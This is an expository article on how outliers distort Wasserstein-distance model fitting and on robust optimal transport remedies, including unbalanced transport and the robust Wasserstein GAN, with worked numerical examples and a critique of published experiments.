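# Outliers in Wasserstein distribution matching, and robust optimal transport as a remedy

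## Wasserstein distance and fitting a model to contaminated data

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest total cost. The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed it in 1781 as a question about shovelling sand. Wasserstein distances use this lowest cost to measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Machine learning researchers use them to train image generators and to adapt a classifier from one kind of data to another. Statisticians use them to fit models whose likelihood they cannot compute.

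In all of these uses, a dataset represents the distribution to be learned, and fitting means bringing the model as close to the dataset as possible. Real datasets contain measurement errors, stray files and sometimes deliberate tampering. A Wasserstein distance includes every sample, so a small share of bad samples can distort the fitted model. Robust optimal transport is a family of modifications meant to prevent this, several of which relax the rule that all the mass must be transported. Other remedies keep the transport problem unchanged and clean the data or change the training loss.

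### Transport plans and the Wasserstein distance

A transport plan is a table of how much mass goes from each point of one distribution to each point of the other. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, illustrate it with an operator who wants to ship raw material from warehouses to factories as cheaply as possible. Each warehouse holds a fixed stock, each factory needs a fixed amount, and a haulier charges a set price per unit on each route. One warehouse may supply several factories. Monge's formulation did not allow such splitting, and for some pairs of distributions it has no solution. Kantorovich's 1942 formulation allows splitting and turns the search for the cheapest plan into a linear program, which standard solvers can handle.

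Take three places on a line, at positions 0, 1 and 3. Distribution P has mass 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at these places, and distribution Q has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One plan for turning P into Q looks like this:

| | to 0 | to 1 | to 3 | mass in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| from 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| from 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| mass in Q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row must add up to the mass of P at that position, and each column must add up to the mass of Q at that position. These requirements are called the marginal constraints, and many tables satisfy them. For example, a plan could leave the mass at position 1 where it is and move 0.3 directly from 0 to 3.

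Which plan is cheapest depends on how cost grows with distance. Suppose that moving a unit of mass over distance d costs d^p, for some p of at least 1. The Wasserstein distance W_p is the p-th root of the lowest total cost:

W_p(P, Q) = ( min over T of Σ T(x, y) · d(x, y)^p )^(1/p)

Here T ranges over all plans that satisfy the marginal constraints. With p = 1, the plan in the table has a transport cost of 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9, the same as the direct haul's 0.3 × 3. With p = 2, the plan in the table costs 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.5 and the direct haul costs 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. So W_1 is 0.9 and W_2 is the square root of 1.5, about 1.22. Raising p gives long journeys more weight relative to short ones. W_p is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric, is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and obeys the triangle inequality.

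Exact solvers become slow on large datasets. With n points on each side, the best bound that Peyré and Cuturi give for the network simplex method grows roughly as n³. Much large-scale work therefore solves a modified problem, which adds a penalty with weight λ that favours spread-out plans (the penalty is the negative entropy of the table). The solution is a table with entries exp(−cost/λ), with each row and each column multiplied by a suitable number. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds these numbers by rescaling the rows to their correct sums, then the columns, which disturbs the rows again, and repeating until both sets of sums are correct. Each pass needs only matrix-vector products, which suit graphics processors, and a 2013 paper by Cuturi brought the method into wide use in machine learning. Peyré and Cuturi cite an analysis in which the number of operations for a fixed accuracy grows as n²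 log n. If λ is very small, convergence slows, and tiny entries round to zero and cause divisions by zero unless the program works with logarithms. If λ is very large, the plan ignores cost and spreads each point's mass over all the targets in proportion to their size, which in the example above raises the transport cost from 0.9 to 1.5 at p = 1. The marginal constraints still apply, so the entropy penalty alone does not let a plan leave out a bad sample.

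### The dual form and the critic

For p = 1 there is another way to compute the distance, without any plan. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem states that

W_1(P, Q) = max over f of ( average of f under P − average of f under Q )

where f runs over all functions that satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of points. Such a function gives each point a score, and the score never changes faster than the distance covered. Mathematicians call it 1-Lipschitz; "slope at most 1" means the same thing.

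To see why a gap between average scores measures the cost of moving mass, take any plan T and any f with slope at most 1. Because T satisfies the marginal constraints, the gap between the two averages equals Σ T(x, y) · (f(x) − f(y)), which is the drop in score summed over all the mass moved. No drop can exceed the distance travelled, so the total cannot exceed the cost of the plan. Every f therefore gives a lower bound on W_1, and every plan gives an upper bound. By the theorem, the largest lower bound equals the smallest upper bound.

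In the example, f(x) = −x has average −0.9 under P and −1.8 under Q. The gap of 0.9 equals the cost of the plan in the table, which proves that both f and the plan are optimal. The limit on the slope is necessary because without it, multiplying f by ten would make the gap ten times larger.

### Minimum distance estimation

Choosing from a family of models the one closest to the data under a given distance is called minimum distance estimation. Bernton, Jacob and colleagues (2017), in *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance*, trace the idea to the statistician Jacob Wolfowitz in 1957 and write it as

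estimate = the θ that minimises D(data, model with parameter θ)

where D is whatever distance the statistician prefers and "data" means the distribution that puts mass 1/n on each of n samples.

Some choices of D are unsuitable. Total variation distance is the share of mass that must move to turn one distribution into another, regardless of how far it moves. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in mass, so for P and Q above it is 0.3, and it would still be 0.3 if the third place lay at 3,000 instead of 3. (Some textbooks, including Peyré's *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), leave out the half and report double the figure.) A model with a smooth density puts no mass on the finitely many points in a dataset, so the total variation distance between model and data is 1 whatever the parameter. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which underlies maximum likelihood, is infinite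 in the same situation. Neither can be used to rank parameters without a smoothing step.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) compares Wasserstein distance with total variation using uniform distributions on two parallel line segments, one fixed and the other offset by θ. W_1 between them is |θ|, while total variation is 1 unless θ = 0, when it is 0. Gradient descent on W_1 therefore moves the segments closer together, but total variation has zero gradient whenever θ ≠ 0, so it gives no direction to move.

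Bernton and colleagues also prove a consistency result. Under mild conditions, as the dataset grows, the minimum Wasserstein estimate approaches the parameter whose model is nearest to the distribution that generated the data, even if no parameter reproduces that distribution exactly. If the data are contaminated, that distribution includes the contamination, so collecting more samples from the same source does not remove the resulting error.

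### The Wasserstein GAN and other uses

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into samples such as images, and a second network that compares those samples with real ones. In an ordinary GAN, the second network outputs the probability that a sample is real. Arjovsky and colleagues call the second network in their Wasserstein GAN the critic, and it serves as f in the dual formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the critic outputs an unrestricted real number because the dual formula requires a score rather than a probability.

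Training alternates between the two networks. At each critic step, the program draws 64 real samples and 64 generated ones and adjusts the critic's weights to widen the gap between their average scores. It then clips every weight to the range −0.01 to 0.01, which keeps the critic's slope bounded. After five critic steps, the program updates the generator once, changing its parameters so that its samples score higher and the gap narrows. The critic estimates W_1 and the generator reduces it, so the whole procedure is minimum distance estimation under W_1. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2024) describe it this way in *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*. Much of the work on robust fitting relies on this equivalence, because a more robust distance with a usable dual form yields a more robust GAN.

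Training follows the theory only approximately. *Generative bootstrap processes* (2026) notes that a limited class of neural networks replaces the set of all functions with slope at most 1, and a finite batch of random inputs replaces the generator's full input distribution. Clipping also bounds the slope by an unknown constant instead of by 1, so the critic can at best recover the distance up to a scaling factor. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" but kept it because it was simple and worked well enough. A common alternative is to penalise the critic when its gradient is too large. Even then, training is not guaranteed to find the best f, and a change to the transport problem that looks sound in theory can still fail if it makes the critic harder to train.

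Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020) single out two applications, generative modelling and domain adaptation, in *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*. In domain adaptation, one has labelled examples of one kind, say computer-rendered images, and wants a classifier for another kind, say photographs, that has no labels. A network converts both sets of images into numerical features, and training reduces the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features while the classifier learns from the labelled images. If the two sets of features coincide, the classifier may work on both kinds of image. Here the transport plan matches one dataset with another, so either dataset can contain bad samples.

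Experiments on image generators usually report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where a lower score is better. To compute it, one passes real and generated images through a neural network, fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of features and takes the squared W_2 distance between the two Gaussians. As Peyré explains, this equals the squared distance between the means plus a term that compares the covariances.

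### Two models of contamination

To prove anything about bad data, one has to say how the data went bad. Call the distribution one wants to learn the clean distribution, and let ε, the contamination fraction, be the share of the dataset that is corrupt. The older model goes back to a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber and treats the observed data as draws from a mixture:

observed = (1 − ε) · clean + ε · arbitrary

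With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 samples, about 950 come from the clean distribution and about 50 from a contaminating distribution. In Huber's model, the contaminating distribution can be any distribution, and an outlier is any sample drawn from it, even one that sits in the middle of the clean data. Balaji and colleagues use the same mixture but require the contaminating distribution to be much farther than the clean one from the distribution that the data are being matched to.

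Nietert and colleagues use a harsher model called strong contamination, in which an adversary sees all n clean samples and may then change up to εn of them in any way. Unlike Huber contamination, this model lets the adversary choose which good samples to destroy. Suppose 40 of 1,000 images show a rare category. At ε = 0.05, Huber contamination would replace about two of those 40 on average, while the adversary could replace all 40 and still change ten other images. A method that only discards suspicious samples could not then recover the category.

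Under strong contamination, the corrupted dataset lies within total variation distance ε of the clean dataset, and under Huber's model, the mixture lies within the same distance of the clean distribution. Both models therefore limit how much mass changes, but not how far it moves. Wasserstein distance, which measures the quality of the fit, also depends on how far the mass moves. A change that is tiny in total variation can be arbitrarily large in W_p, because the marginal constraints require the transport plan to reach the altered mass wherever it lies.

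## How a small fraction of outliers distorts the fit

Suppose the clean distribution puts all its mass at 0, and corruption moves a fraction ε of it to a point at distance L. Only one transport plan satisfies the marginal constraints: it keeps 1 − ε of the mass where it is and carries the remaining ε over the distance L. The total cost is ε·L^p, so

W_p = (ε · L^p)^(1/p) = ε^(1/p) · L

When a fixed fraction ε of the mass lies at distance L, the Wasserstein distance W_p grows in proportion to L, without limit. It also grows with p. If 1% of the mass lies at distance 10, W_1 is 0.1 and W_2 is 1.0. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) gives the formula for p = 1 and contrasts it with total variation distance, which stays at ε however large L is.

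A clean distribution that is spread out fares no better. For p = 1 the bounds from the dual form give an exact answer. Let a fraction ε of the data sit at a point x. One plan leaves 1 − ε of the clean mass in place and sends the rest, taken evenly from the whole clean distribution, to x. Its cost is ε times the average distance from x to the clean distribution. The function f(y) = d(x, y) has slope at most 1, and the gap between its averages under the clean and the contaminated distribution is the same number. The upper and lower bounds coincide, so

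W_1(clean, contaminated) = ε · (average distance from x to the clean distribution)

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Inference via robust optimal transportation*, and Nietert and colleagues state that for every p, W_p tends to infinity as the outlier x moves away. Mukherjee, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, point out that a single sample is enough to cause this for W_2. In a dataset of n samples, a single outlier at distance L has ε = 1/n, so it adds about L/√n to W_2. Among a million samples, an outlier 1,000 units away produces a W_2 of about 1.

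### The value of the distance and the fitted model

These formulas describe the value of the distance, as do many demonstrations that Wasserstein methods are fragile. Ma and colleagues drew two clouds of points in the plane, then redrew one with 20% of its points from a cluster around (−9, −9). Both W_1 and W_2 rose sharply. In another test, they took 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, replaced one with a value x, and multiplied the W_1 distance between the old and new samples by 1,000. The result grows without bound as x moves away, because it equals the distance between x and the draw it replaced.

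Fitting a model means finding the parameter that gives the smallest distance. An outlier that adds the same amount to the distance at every parameter doesn't change which parameter is best. The damage to the fit therefore depends on how much the outlier's contribution varies across parameters.

An example shows how far apart the two effects can be. Let 90% of the data come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the other 10% sit at 10. The model is N(θ, 1), and the right answer is θ = 0. On a line, the cheapest plan pairs points by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on upwards. As Bernton and colleagues note, the transport cost then depends only on quantiles. The quantile at level s is the value that a fraction s of the distribution lies below. Let D(s) be the data's quantile at level s minus that of N(0, 1). Changing θ moves every quantile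 of the model by θ, so

W_p(data, N(θ, 1))^p = average over s from 0 to 1 of |D(s) − θ|^p

Some values of D are:

| Level s | Data quantile | N(0, 1) quantile | Difference D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.22 | −1.28 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | −0.43 | −0.52 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 10.00 | 1.64 | 8.36 |

The outliers fill the top tenth of the ranks, so the marginal constraints pair them with the top tenth of the model, which is everything above 1.28. The clean data are matched to the rest of the model, so each clean point is paired with a model point somewhat below it. This is why D is positive even at levels far from the outliers.

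Under W_2 the best θ minimises an average of squared deviations, so it is the mean of D. That equals the mean of the data, 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (Jacobs, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for a normal distribution contaminated by a second one. The W_2 fit is the weighted average of the two means, so it shifts without limit as the second mean moves away.

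Under W_1, the best θ minimises an average of absolute deviations, so it is the median of D. D rises steadily over the first 90% of levels and is larger still for the outliers, so its median is its value at s = 0.5, which is 0.14. Moving the outliers farther away does not change the median, because their values of D are already above it.

| Position of outliers | W_2 fit | W_2 at that fit | W_1 fit | W_1 at that fit |
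|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 10 | 29 | 0.14 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 299 | 0.14 | 99.9 |

The W_1 distance grows sharply, as the formula predicts, but the W_1 fit does not move. With the outliers at 10, W_1 is 1.00 at the correct θ = 0, 0.91 at θ = 0.14 and 1.46 at θ = 1.0. All three values are well above zero, but their ranking of the candidates is still sensible.

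Each point pulls on θ in proportion to the distance mass must travel to reach it under W_2, but equally hard at any distance under W_1. This is because, under W_1, moving the model one unit closer to a point shortens the transport by one unit whether the point is at 10 or at 1,000. In any number of dimensions, shifting the whole model by a distance h changes the outliers' contribution to W_1 by at most ε·h.

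The W_1 fit is still biased. For distant outliers on one side, its mean is the 0.5/(1 − ε) quantile of N(0, 1), which is 0.07 at 5% contamination, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%, and becomes infinite at 50%. Fitting the standard deviation as well adds a second error. With 10% of the data at 10, the W_1 fit becomes N(0.19, 1.15²), which matches the quartiles of the data, and the W_2 fit becomes N(1.0, 2.5²). Moving the outliers to 100 leaves the W_1 fit unchanged but raises the standard deviation of the W_2 fit to about 18.

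The claim that a small fraction of outliers can ruin a Wasserstein fit is incomplete without the value of p. Bernton and colleagues used p = 1 in all their numerical experiments because it requires the weakest assumptions about the tails of the data and the model. To illustrate the robustness of W_1, they included an experiment with a heavy-tailed source for which maximum likelihood is not consistent.

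### Generators that can reproduce the outliers

The W_1 fit in the example is stable partly because N(θ, 1) has one peak of fixed width. It cannot put 10% of its mass at 10 and leave the rest with the majority, so the best single position under W_1 is close to the majority. The generator in a mean-estimation experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues is just as rigid, because it adds a vector θ to five-dimensional Gaussian noise. In one setting, the true mean is 1 in every coordinate and the outliers centre on 5. Because an ordinary transport fit here minimises squared distance, 20% contamination moves it 20% of the way to the outliers, about 1.8 from the true mean.

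Image generators are far more flexible. Suppose the model can be any mixture of a normal distribution and a second cluster. The best fit then puts 90% of its mass on N(0, 1) and 10% at 10. Its distance from the data is zero under W_1, W_2 or any other metric. The main peak is in the right place, but one in ten generated samples is an outlier.

Training a Wasserstein GAN leads to the same result. If the generator has so far learned only the clean peak, the data have surplus mass at 10, and the critic can widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated samples by raising its score from the peak towards 10 at the maximum slope of 1. The generator's updates move samples up that slope until a tenth of them have reached 10 and the critic can no longer produce a gap. The slope is the same for outliers at 1,000, so the equal pull that protected the rigid model gives no protection here.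 A real network reproduces the cluster less cleanly because it maps a connected cloud of random inputs continuously to outputs, so it cannot produce two separate clusters without some samples in between.

By the formula for W_1 given earlier, this perfect copy of the data lies 1.0 from the clean distribution, while the rigid model that W_1 selected, N(0.14, 1), lies 0.14 from it. Flexibility has therefore made the result about seven times worse by this measure. Unlike the rigid model, the generator produces recognisable outliers, while its typical samples look normal. Image generators show the same pattern when handwritten digits contaminate a set of photographs, as the next section describes.

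### A Wasserstein GAN that seemed stable under contamination

Liu (2026), in *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs*, reports results that appear to contradict all this. Liu studies the tax reform that Kansas passed in 2012 using synthetic control, a method in economics for estimating what would have happened without a policy. The method builds a substitute for Kansas by mixing the income distributions of other states, called donors, weighted so that the mixture resembles Kansas before the reform. Liu chooses the weights by minimising W_1 with a critic network.

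The contamination test simulates four donors, each with 300 observations in each of three periods, and a target that is a mixture of the donors with weights 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. Liu replaced between 1% and 4% of the target's observations with draws from a wide normal distribution far out in the right tail. Over 100 simulations, the root-mean-square error of the estimated weights was about 0.06 for the Wasserstein GAN and about 0.39 for a rival method that minimises the squared difference between cumulative distribution curves.

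The theory predicts some stability, because the model is rigid, with no donor having a cluster in the far tail, and W_1 limits each outlier's influence. Liu offers a similar explanation based on the critic's bounded slope. The appendix tables, however, suggest a simpler one. The algorithm starts from equal weights and seems hardly to have moved from them. In every period and at every level of contamination, the average errors (estimate minus true weight) for the four donors are 0.10, 0, −0.10 and 0, to within 0.005, which makes the average estimate about 0.25 for each donor.

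Equal weights, with no fitting, have an error of 0.071. In a separate check with 4% contamination, Liu varied the settings of the critic network, and the error stayed between 0.0706 and 0.0725 except at the fastest learning rate, which moved the estimates more and raised the error to 0.089. The table for 1% contamination also lists average W_1 distances. The Wasserstein GAN's are higher than the rival method's in all three periods (0.49 against 0.46 in the first), which should not happen if it had successfully minimised W_1.

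The rival method's failure is also poor evidence about outliers. Its estimates vary enormously, but hardly more at 4% contamination than at 1%, and without an uncontaminated run it is unclear how much the outliers contributed. A more likely cause is that the donors differ only by shifts in their averages, so many sets of weights fit almost equally well. The size of the failure is also uncertain, because the method's error is 0.225 in the check on network settings.

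A distant outlier raises the rival's loss across the whole gap between the bulk of the data and the outlier, as Liu argues. But every donor's cumulative curve has practically reached 1 there, so the extra loss is the same for all choices of weights and cannot favour one over another. Liu's argument confuses the size of the loss with the choice of weights that minimises it.

Another simulation in the same paper agrees better with the theory. The target is an equal mixture of Poisson distributions with means 5 and 20, so it has two peaks, and the donors are single-peaked with means 2, 12, 18 and 25. The W_1 fit reproduced both peaks, while a method that averages quantiles produced one peak between them. Recovering the second peak was correct here because it was real, but the same fit would also have reproduced a peak made of corrupted records. If the contamination test had included a donor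 whose data lay near the outliers, a working W_1 fit would probably have assigned it weight.

### When every sample has moved a little

Ordinary Wasserstein fitting is well suited to a different kind of corruption, in which all the samples move but none moves far. A badly calibrated sensor or a rounding rule can cause this. In *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, Dobriban (2025) calls it Wasserstein contamination and contrasts it with Huber's model, in which a few samples may move any distance.

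If no sample has moved farther than ρ, pairing each sample with its original gives a transport plan with cost at most ρ^p, so the W_p distance between the clean and observed data is at most ρ. If the model family contains the clean distribution, the fitted model is at least as close to the observed distribution as the clean one is, so it also lies within ρ of the observed distribution. By the triangle inequality, it lies within 2ρ of the clean distribution. This bound holds for every p and for both flexible and rigid generators. If a fraction ε of the samples are outliers that have moved up to a distance L, the same argument gives a bound of only 2·ε^(1/p)·L, which is useless when L is large.

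If every reading in a dataset is 0.1 too high, W_1 between the true and recorded values is 0.1, while total variation can be 1, as with the parallel line segments earlier. Discarding the most suspicious 10% of samples does not help, because the remaining 90% are also 0.1 too high.

The mean and the median illustrate the trade-off. *On the attainment of the Wasserstein--Cramer--Rao lower bound* (2025) compares two estimates of the centre of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal. The W_2 estimate is the sample mean, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the sample median. The median is more precise on clean data. However, adding a little noise to every observation increases the variance of the mean less than that of the median, and in that sense the W_2 estimate is more robust. The median is more robust to a single very distant outlier, which shifts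 the mean substantially but barely moves the median.

Dobriban reports similar findings for harder problems. Earlier work had shown that Wasserstein GANs can be close to optimal under Wasserstein contamination, meaning that no method could do much better in the worst case. A result that Dobriban obtained with help from GPT-5 Pro concerns estimating the height of a density at one point. With n samples in d dimensions, a density of smoothness s, and shifts whose r-th-power average is at most ρ, the best achievable squared error is of the order of

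max( n^(−2s/(2s+d)), ρ^(2s/(s+1+d/r)) )

The first term is the error on clean data, so shifts below a certain size do not change the rate. Above that size, the second term dominates and more data does not help. Ordinary kernel smoothing, which averages over nearby samples, achieves this rate with an averaging window widened to suit ρ. Under Huber contamination, such averages can fail badly, so statisticians use methods based on medians instead.

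Real datasets can have both problems. Jacobs and colleagues therefore study data in which a fraction 1 − ε comes from a distribution within W_2 distance ρ of the model and the rest can come from anywhere. Several parameters may then be equally compatible with the data, even with unlimited samples, because nothing distinguishes a small shift of the samples from a small change in the parameter. A method for such data has to tolerate small movements, as Wasserstein distance does, without requiring a match for every sample.

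## Reweighting samples: unbalanced transport and the robust Wasserstein GAN

One way to protect a fit from outliers is to keep every sample in the transport problem but let a sample's weight fall when its transport cost is high. The optimisation determines the weights, so nobody has to decide beforehand which samples are bad. Weights can also take intermediate values, so a doubtful sample may count for half.

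### A penalty in place of the marginal constraints

Unbalanced transport drops the marginal constraints and charges for departures from them instead. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On Robust Optimal Transport*, write the problem as

min over T of Σ T(x, y) · c(x, y) + τ₁ · KL(row sums of T, P) + τ₂ · KL(column sums of T, Q)

Here c(x, y) is the cost of moving one unit of mass from x to y, and T can be any table of non-negative numbers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in a form that also works when the masses do not add up to 1:

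KL(m, a) = Σ ( m · log(m/a) − m + a )

A very large τ restores the marginal constraints, while a small one lets the plan abandon mass cheaply.

To see what the penalty does to a single sample, suppose that it has mass a, that each unit costs c to move, and that the other side can absorb whatever arrives. Keeping mass m costs m·c + τ(m log(m/a) − m + a). The derivative with respect to m is c + τ log(m/a), which is zero at

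m = a · e^(−c/τ)

The retained mass therefore falls exponentially with cost, on a scale set by τ. Substituting this m into the formula gives the sample's contribution to the total, τa(1 − e^(−c/τ)), which never exceeds τa however far away the sample lies.

The retained fraction depends on the divergence. With the χ² divergence, the penalty is τa(m/a − 1)²/2, and the same calculation gives a fraction of 1 − c/τ, which reaches zero at c = τ.

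| Cost of moving the sample, c/τ | Fraction kept under KL | Fraction kept under χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0 |

In a full problem, matching one sample to a place in the model leaves less room there for the others, so the exponential law holds for a sample's dual potential f instead of its own transport cost. The dual potential is the rate at which the lowest total transport cost rises as the sample gains mass. It is high for a distant outlier because any mass added there must travel a long way. Le and colleagues' optimality conditions give a retained fraction proportional to e^(−f/τ), and *Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2019) contains the corresponding condition for a general divergence.

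Unbalanced transport can make a model hard to fit when it is far from the data, because the plan discards most of the mass. Suppose the whole model lies at cost c from the whole dataset, with the same τ on both sides. The best plan then keeps only e^(−c/2τ) of the mass. At c = 10τ that is 0.7%, and the objective is nearly flat, so it barely changes as the model moves closer. Le and colleagues prevent this by requiring the reweighted distributions to have total mass 1, so weight can move between samples but cannot disappear. They call this robust optimal transport when it relaxes both sides, and semi-constrained when it relaxes only one. The semi-constrained form suits a contaminated dataset and a clean model. In their example with two one-dimensional Gaussians, each with 10% outliers, the normalised version removed the bumps in the tails and otherwise kept the shape of the distributions,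 while the marginals from unbalanced transport differed greatly from the originals.

Sinkhorn's algorithm needs a small change to solve the semi-constrained problem. With an entropy penalty of weight λ, the modified algorithm takes the multiplier that would restore a row's correct sum and raises it to the power τ/(τ + λ). An outlier's row needs a huge multiplier, so the weaker correction leaves its sum well below the original mass. The research group's own summary, *On Robust Optimal Transport* (VinAI, 2021), demonstrates the two-sided version on colour transfer, which gives one image the palette of another. When green or red pixels were scattered over the images, ordinary transport carried the stray colours into the result and the robust version left them out.

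### From two critics to one

Balaji and colleagues wanted to use such a relaxed distance to train GANs, which requires a dual form that neural networks can handle. Earlier mathematical work supplied one with two functions, φ for the data and ψ for the generated samples. With χ² penalties it maximises the average of φ plus the average of ψ, subject to φ ≤ 1/2, ψ ≤ 1/2 and

(1 − √(1 − 2φ(x))) + (1 − √(1 − 2ψ(y))) ≤ c(x, y) for every x and y

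Balaji and colleagues gave each function its own network, built the upper limits into the networks and enforced the joint constraint with a penalty on random pairs of real and generated images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the loss curve stayed flat and the generator produced noise, even after they searched over training settings. They attribute the failure partly to using two critics. The joint constraint is also hard to enforce, because it applies to every pairing of a real image with a possible output, and a batch can check only a few pairs.

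Their appendix suggests another possible cause. With D₁ = 2φ and D₂ = 2ψ, the printed penalty is the larger of zero and √(1 − D₁) + √(1 − D₂) + c − 2. This expression is positive when the constraint holds with slack and negative when the critics violate it, so the penalty has the wrong sign and pushes both critics to their upper limits. If the code contained the same formula, that error alone would produce a flat loss curve. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the two-function dual cannot be trained.

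The replacement is simpler in any case. Instead of adding a penalty, Balaji and colleagues set a limit on how far the weights may depart from equality:

robust W_1(P, Q) = min over P′ of W_1(P′, Q), subject to χ²(P′, P) ≤ ρ

P′ is the dataset with new weights. If W(x) is a sample's weight relative to its original share, so that W averages 1, then χ²(P′, P) is half the average of (W − 1)². The permitted weights form a ball around equal weights, and ρ sets the ball's size. This ρ is unrelated to the shift ρ in the previous section. The model's samples are not reweighted.

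For any given P′, the remaining problem is an ordinary Wasserstein distance with ordinary marginal constraints. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem applies to it unchanged, and one critic is enough:

min over W, max over f of ( average of W(x) · f(x) over the data − average of f over generated samples )

A third network computes the weights W. Its last layer replaces negative outputs with zero, and the program divides the outputs by their average over a batch of 128 images so that the weights average 1. A penalty with coefficient 1,000 applies whenever the average of (W − 1)² exceeds 2ρ. Training updates the critic at every step, and the weight network and the generator at every fifth step.

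The weight network and the generator are both trained to reduce the gap that the critic is trained to increase. For a fixed critic f, the best weights have the form max(0, A − B·f(x)), with A and B chosen to satisfy the two constraints. The critic gives high scores to real samples that the generator does not yet produce, so those samples receive less weight.

### The bound and the radius for full removal

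Balaji and colleagues prove that distant outliers need not inflate the robust distance. Let a fraction ε of the data be outliers, and let k be the distance between outliers and clean data divided by the distance between clean data and model, with k at least 1. Then

robust W_1(data, model) ≤ max(1, 1 + kε − k√(2ρε(1 − ε))) · W_1(clean data, model)

The proof considers only weightings that give the outliers a total share β and the clean samples the rest, without changing proportions within either group. One valid transport plan moves each group by its own optimal plan. By the triangle inequality, the transport cost per unit of mass is at most k + 1 times as large for the outliers as for the clean data, so the combined cost is at most (1 + βk) · W_1(clean data, model). The χ² divergence of this weighting from the original is (β − ε)²/(2ε(1 − ε)). Setting this equal to ρ gives the smallest permitted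 share, β = ε − √(2ρε(1 − ε)), and substituting that share into the combined cost gives the bound.

Removing the outliers completely means β = 0. The divergence is then ε²/(2ε(1 − ε)), so the necessary radius is

ρ = ε / (2(1 − ε))

The same ρ follows directly from the weights. Each outlier has W = 0 and each clean sample has W = 1/(1 − ε), so the average of (W − 1)² is ε + ε²/(1 − ε) = ε/(1 − ε), and ρ is half of that. In the running example, with 10% of the data at 10, ρ = 0.1/1.8 = 0.056. At this radius √(2ρε(1 − ε)) equals ε, so the two terms containing k cancel and the constant is 1, however far away the outliers are.

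A smaller radius does not provide this protection. At ρ = 0.028, at least 2.9% of the weight must stay on the outliers, so the robust distance still grows without limit as they move away. The penalised form is less restrictive because it always allows a sample to be removed, at a penalty.

Too large a radius ρ makes the fit ambiguous. If the model is N(θ, 1), ρ = 0.056 gives zero distance only at θ = 0, the correct value. With ρ = 0.1, the reweighting can also reshape the clean data, and the distance is zero for every θ between −0.28 and 0.28.

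Even with the correct radius, a flexible generator can minimise the robust distance and still produce outliers. The theorem bounds the distance between the data and a given model, but does not establish which model minimises it. A generator that produces only N(0, 1) has zero robust distance, since the weights can remove the outliers. But a generator that copies the contaminated data also has zero robust distance, with no reweighting, and so does any mixture with between 0% and 20% of its mass at 10. A soft penalty on the data's weights would favour the contaminated copy, because removing the outliers incurs the penalty and copying them does not.

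So if the robust GAN leaves outliers out, training must be part of the reason. An untrained generator does not produce the outliers, and the weight network can reduce their weight before the generator learns to produce them. A continuous generator also has difficulty producing separate clusters, which may help exclude the outliers.

### Digits among photographs

Balaji and colleagues tested the robust Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10 after replacing some of the photographs with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, keeping the total at 50,000 images. They measured FID against the clean photographs. The ordinary Wasserstein GAN generated digits as well as photographs, and its FID worsened as the share of digits grew. The robust version generated only photographs, and its FID stayed good even when the share of digits was large. The pattern was the same when they used uniform noise instead of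 digits. The weights of digits and photographs formed clearly separate groups, with lower weights for the digits.

One run varied the radius. The middle column below gives the largest share of data that the weights can remove completely at each radius, calculated from the formula above.

| Radius ρ | Largest removable share | FID with MNIST outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 37.5 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 34.7 |
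| 0.05 | 9% | 31.9 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 29.9 |
| 0.15 | 23% | 30.2 |

Increasing ρ to 0.1 achieves most of the gain, and a somewhat larger radius does little harm. Balaji and colleagues also trained on the DomainNet sketches, a dataset that already contains photographs and other outliers. A standard GAN reproduced some of these outliers, while the robust GAN generated only images that looked like sketches, and its weight network gave the outliers low weights.

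The domain adaptation experiment, from computer-rendered images to photographs, used the twelve-class benchmark VisDA-17. Graphics memory limited batches to about 28 images, too few to normalise weights within a batch, so the program kept one weight for each photograph and found the weights by convex optimisation. With a ResNet-50 image network, the weighted method reached 71.5% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for ordinary adversarial training and 70.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

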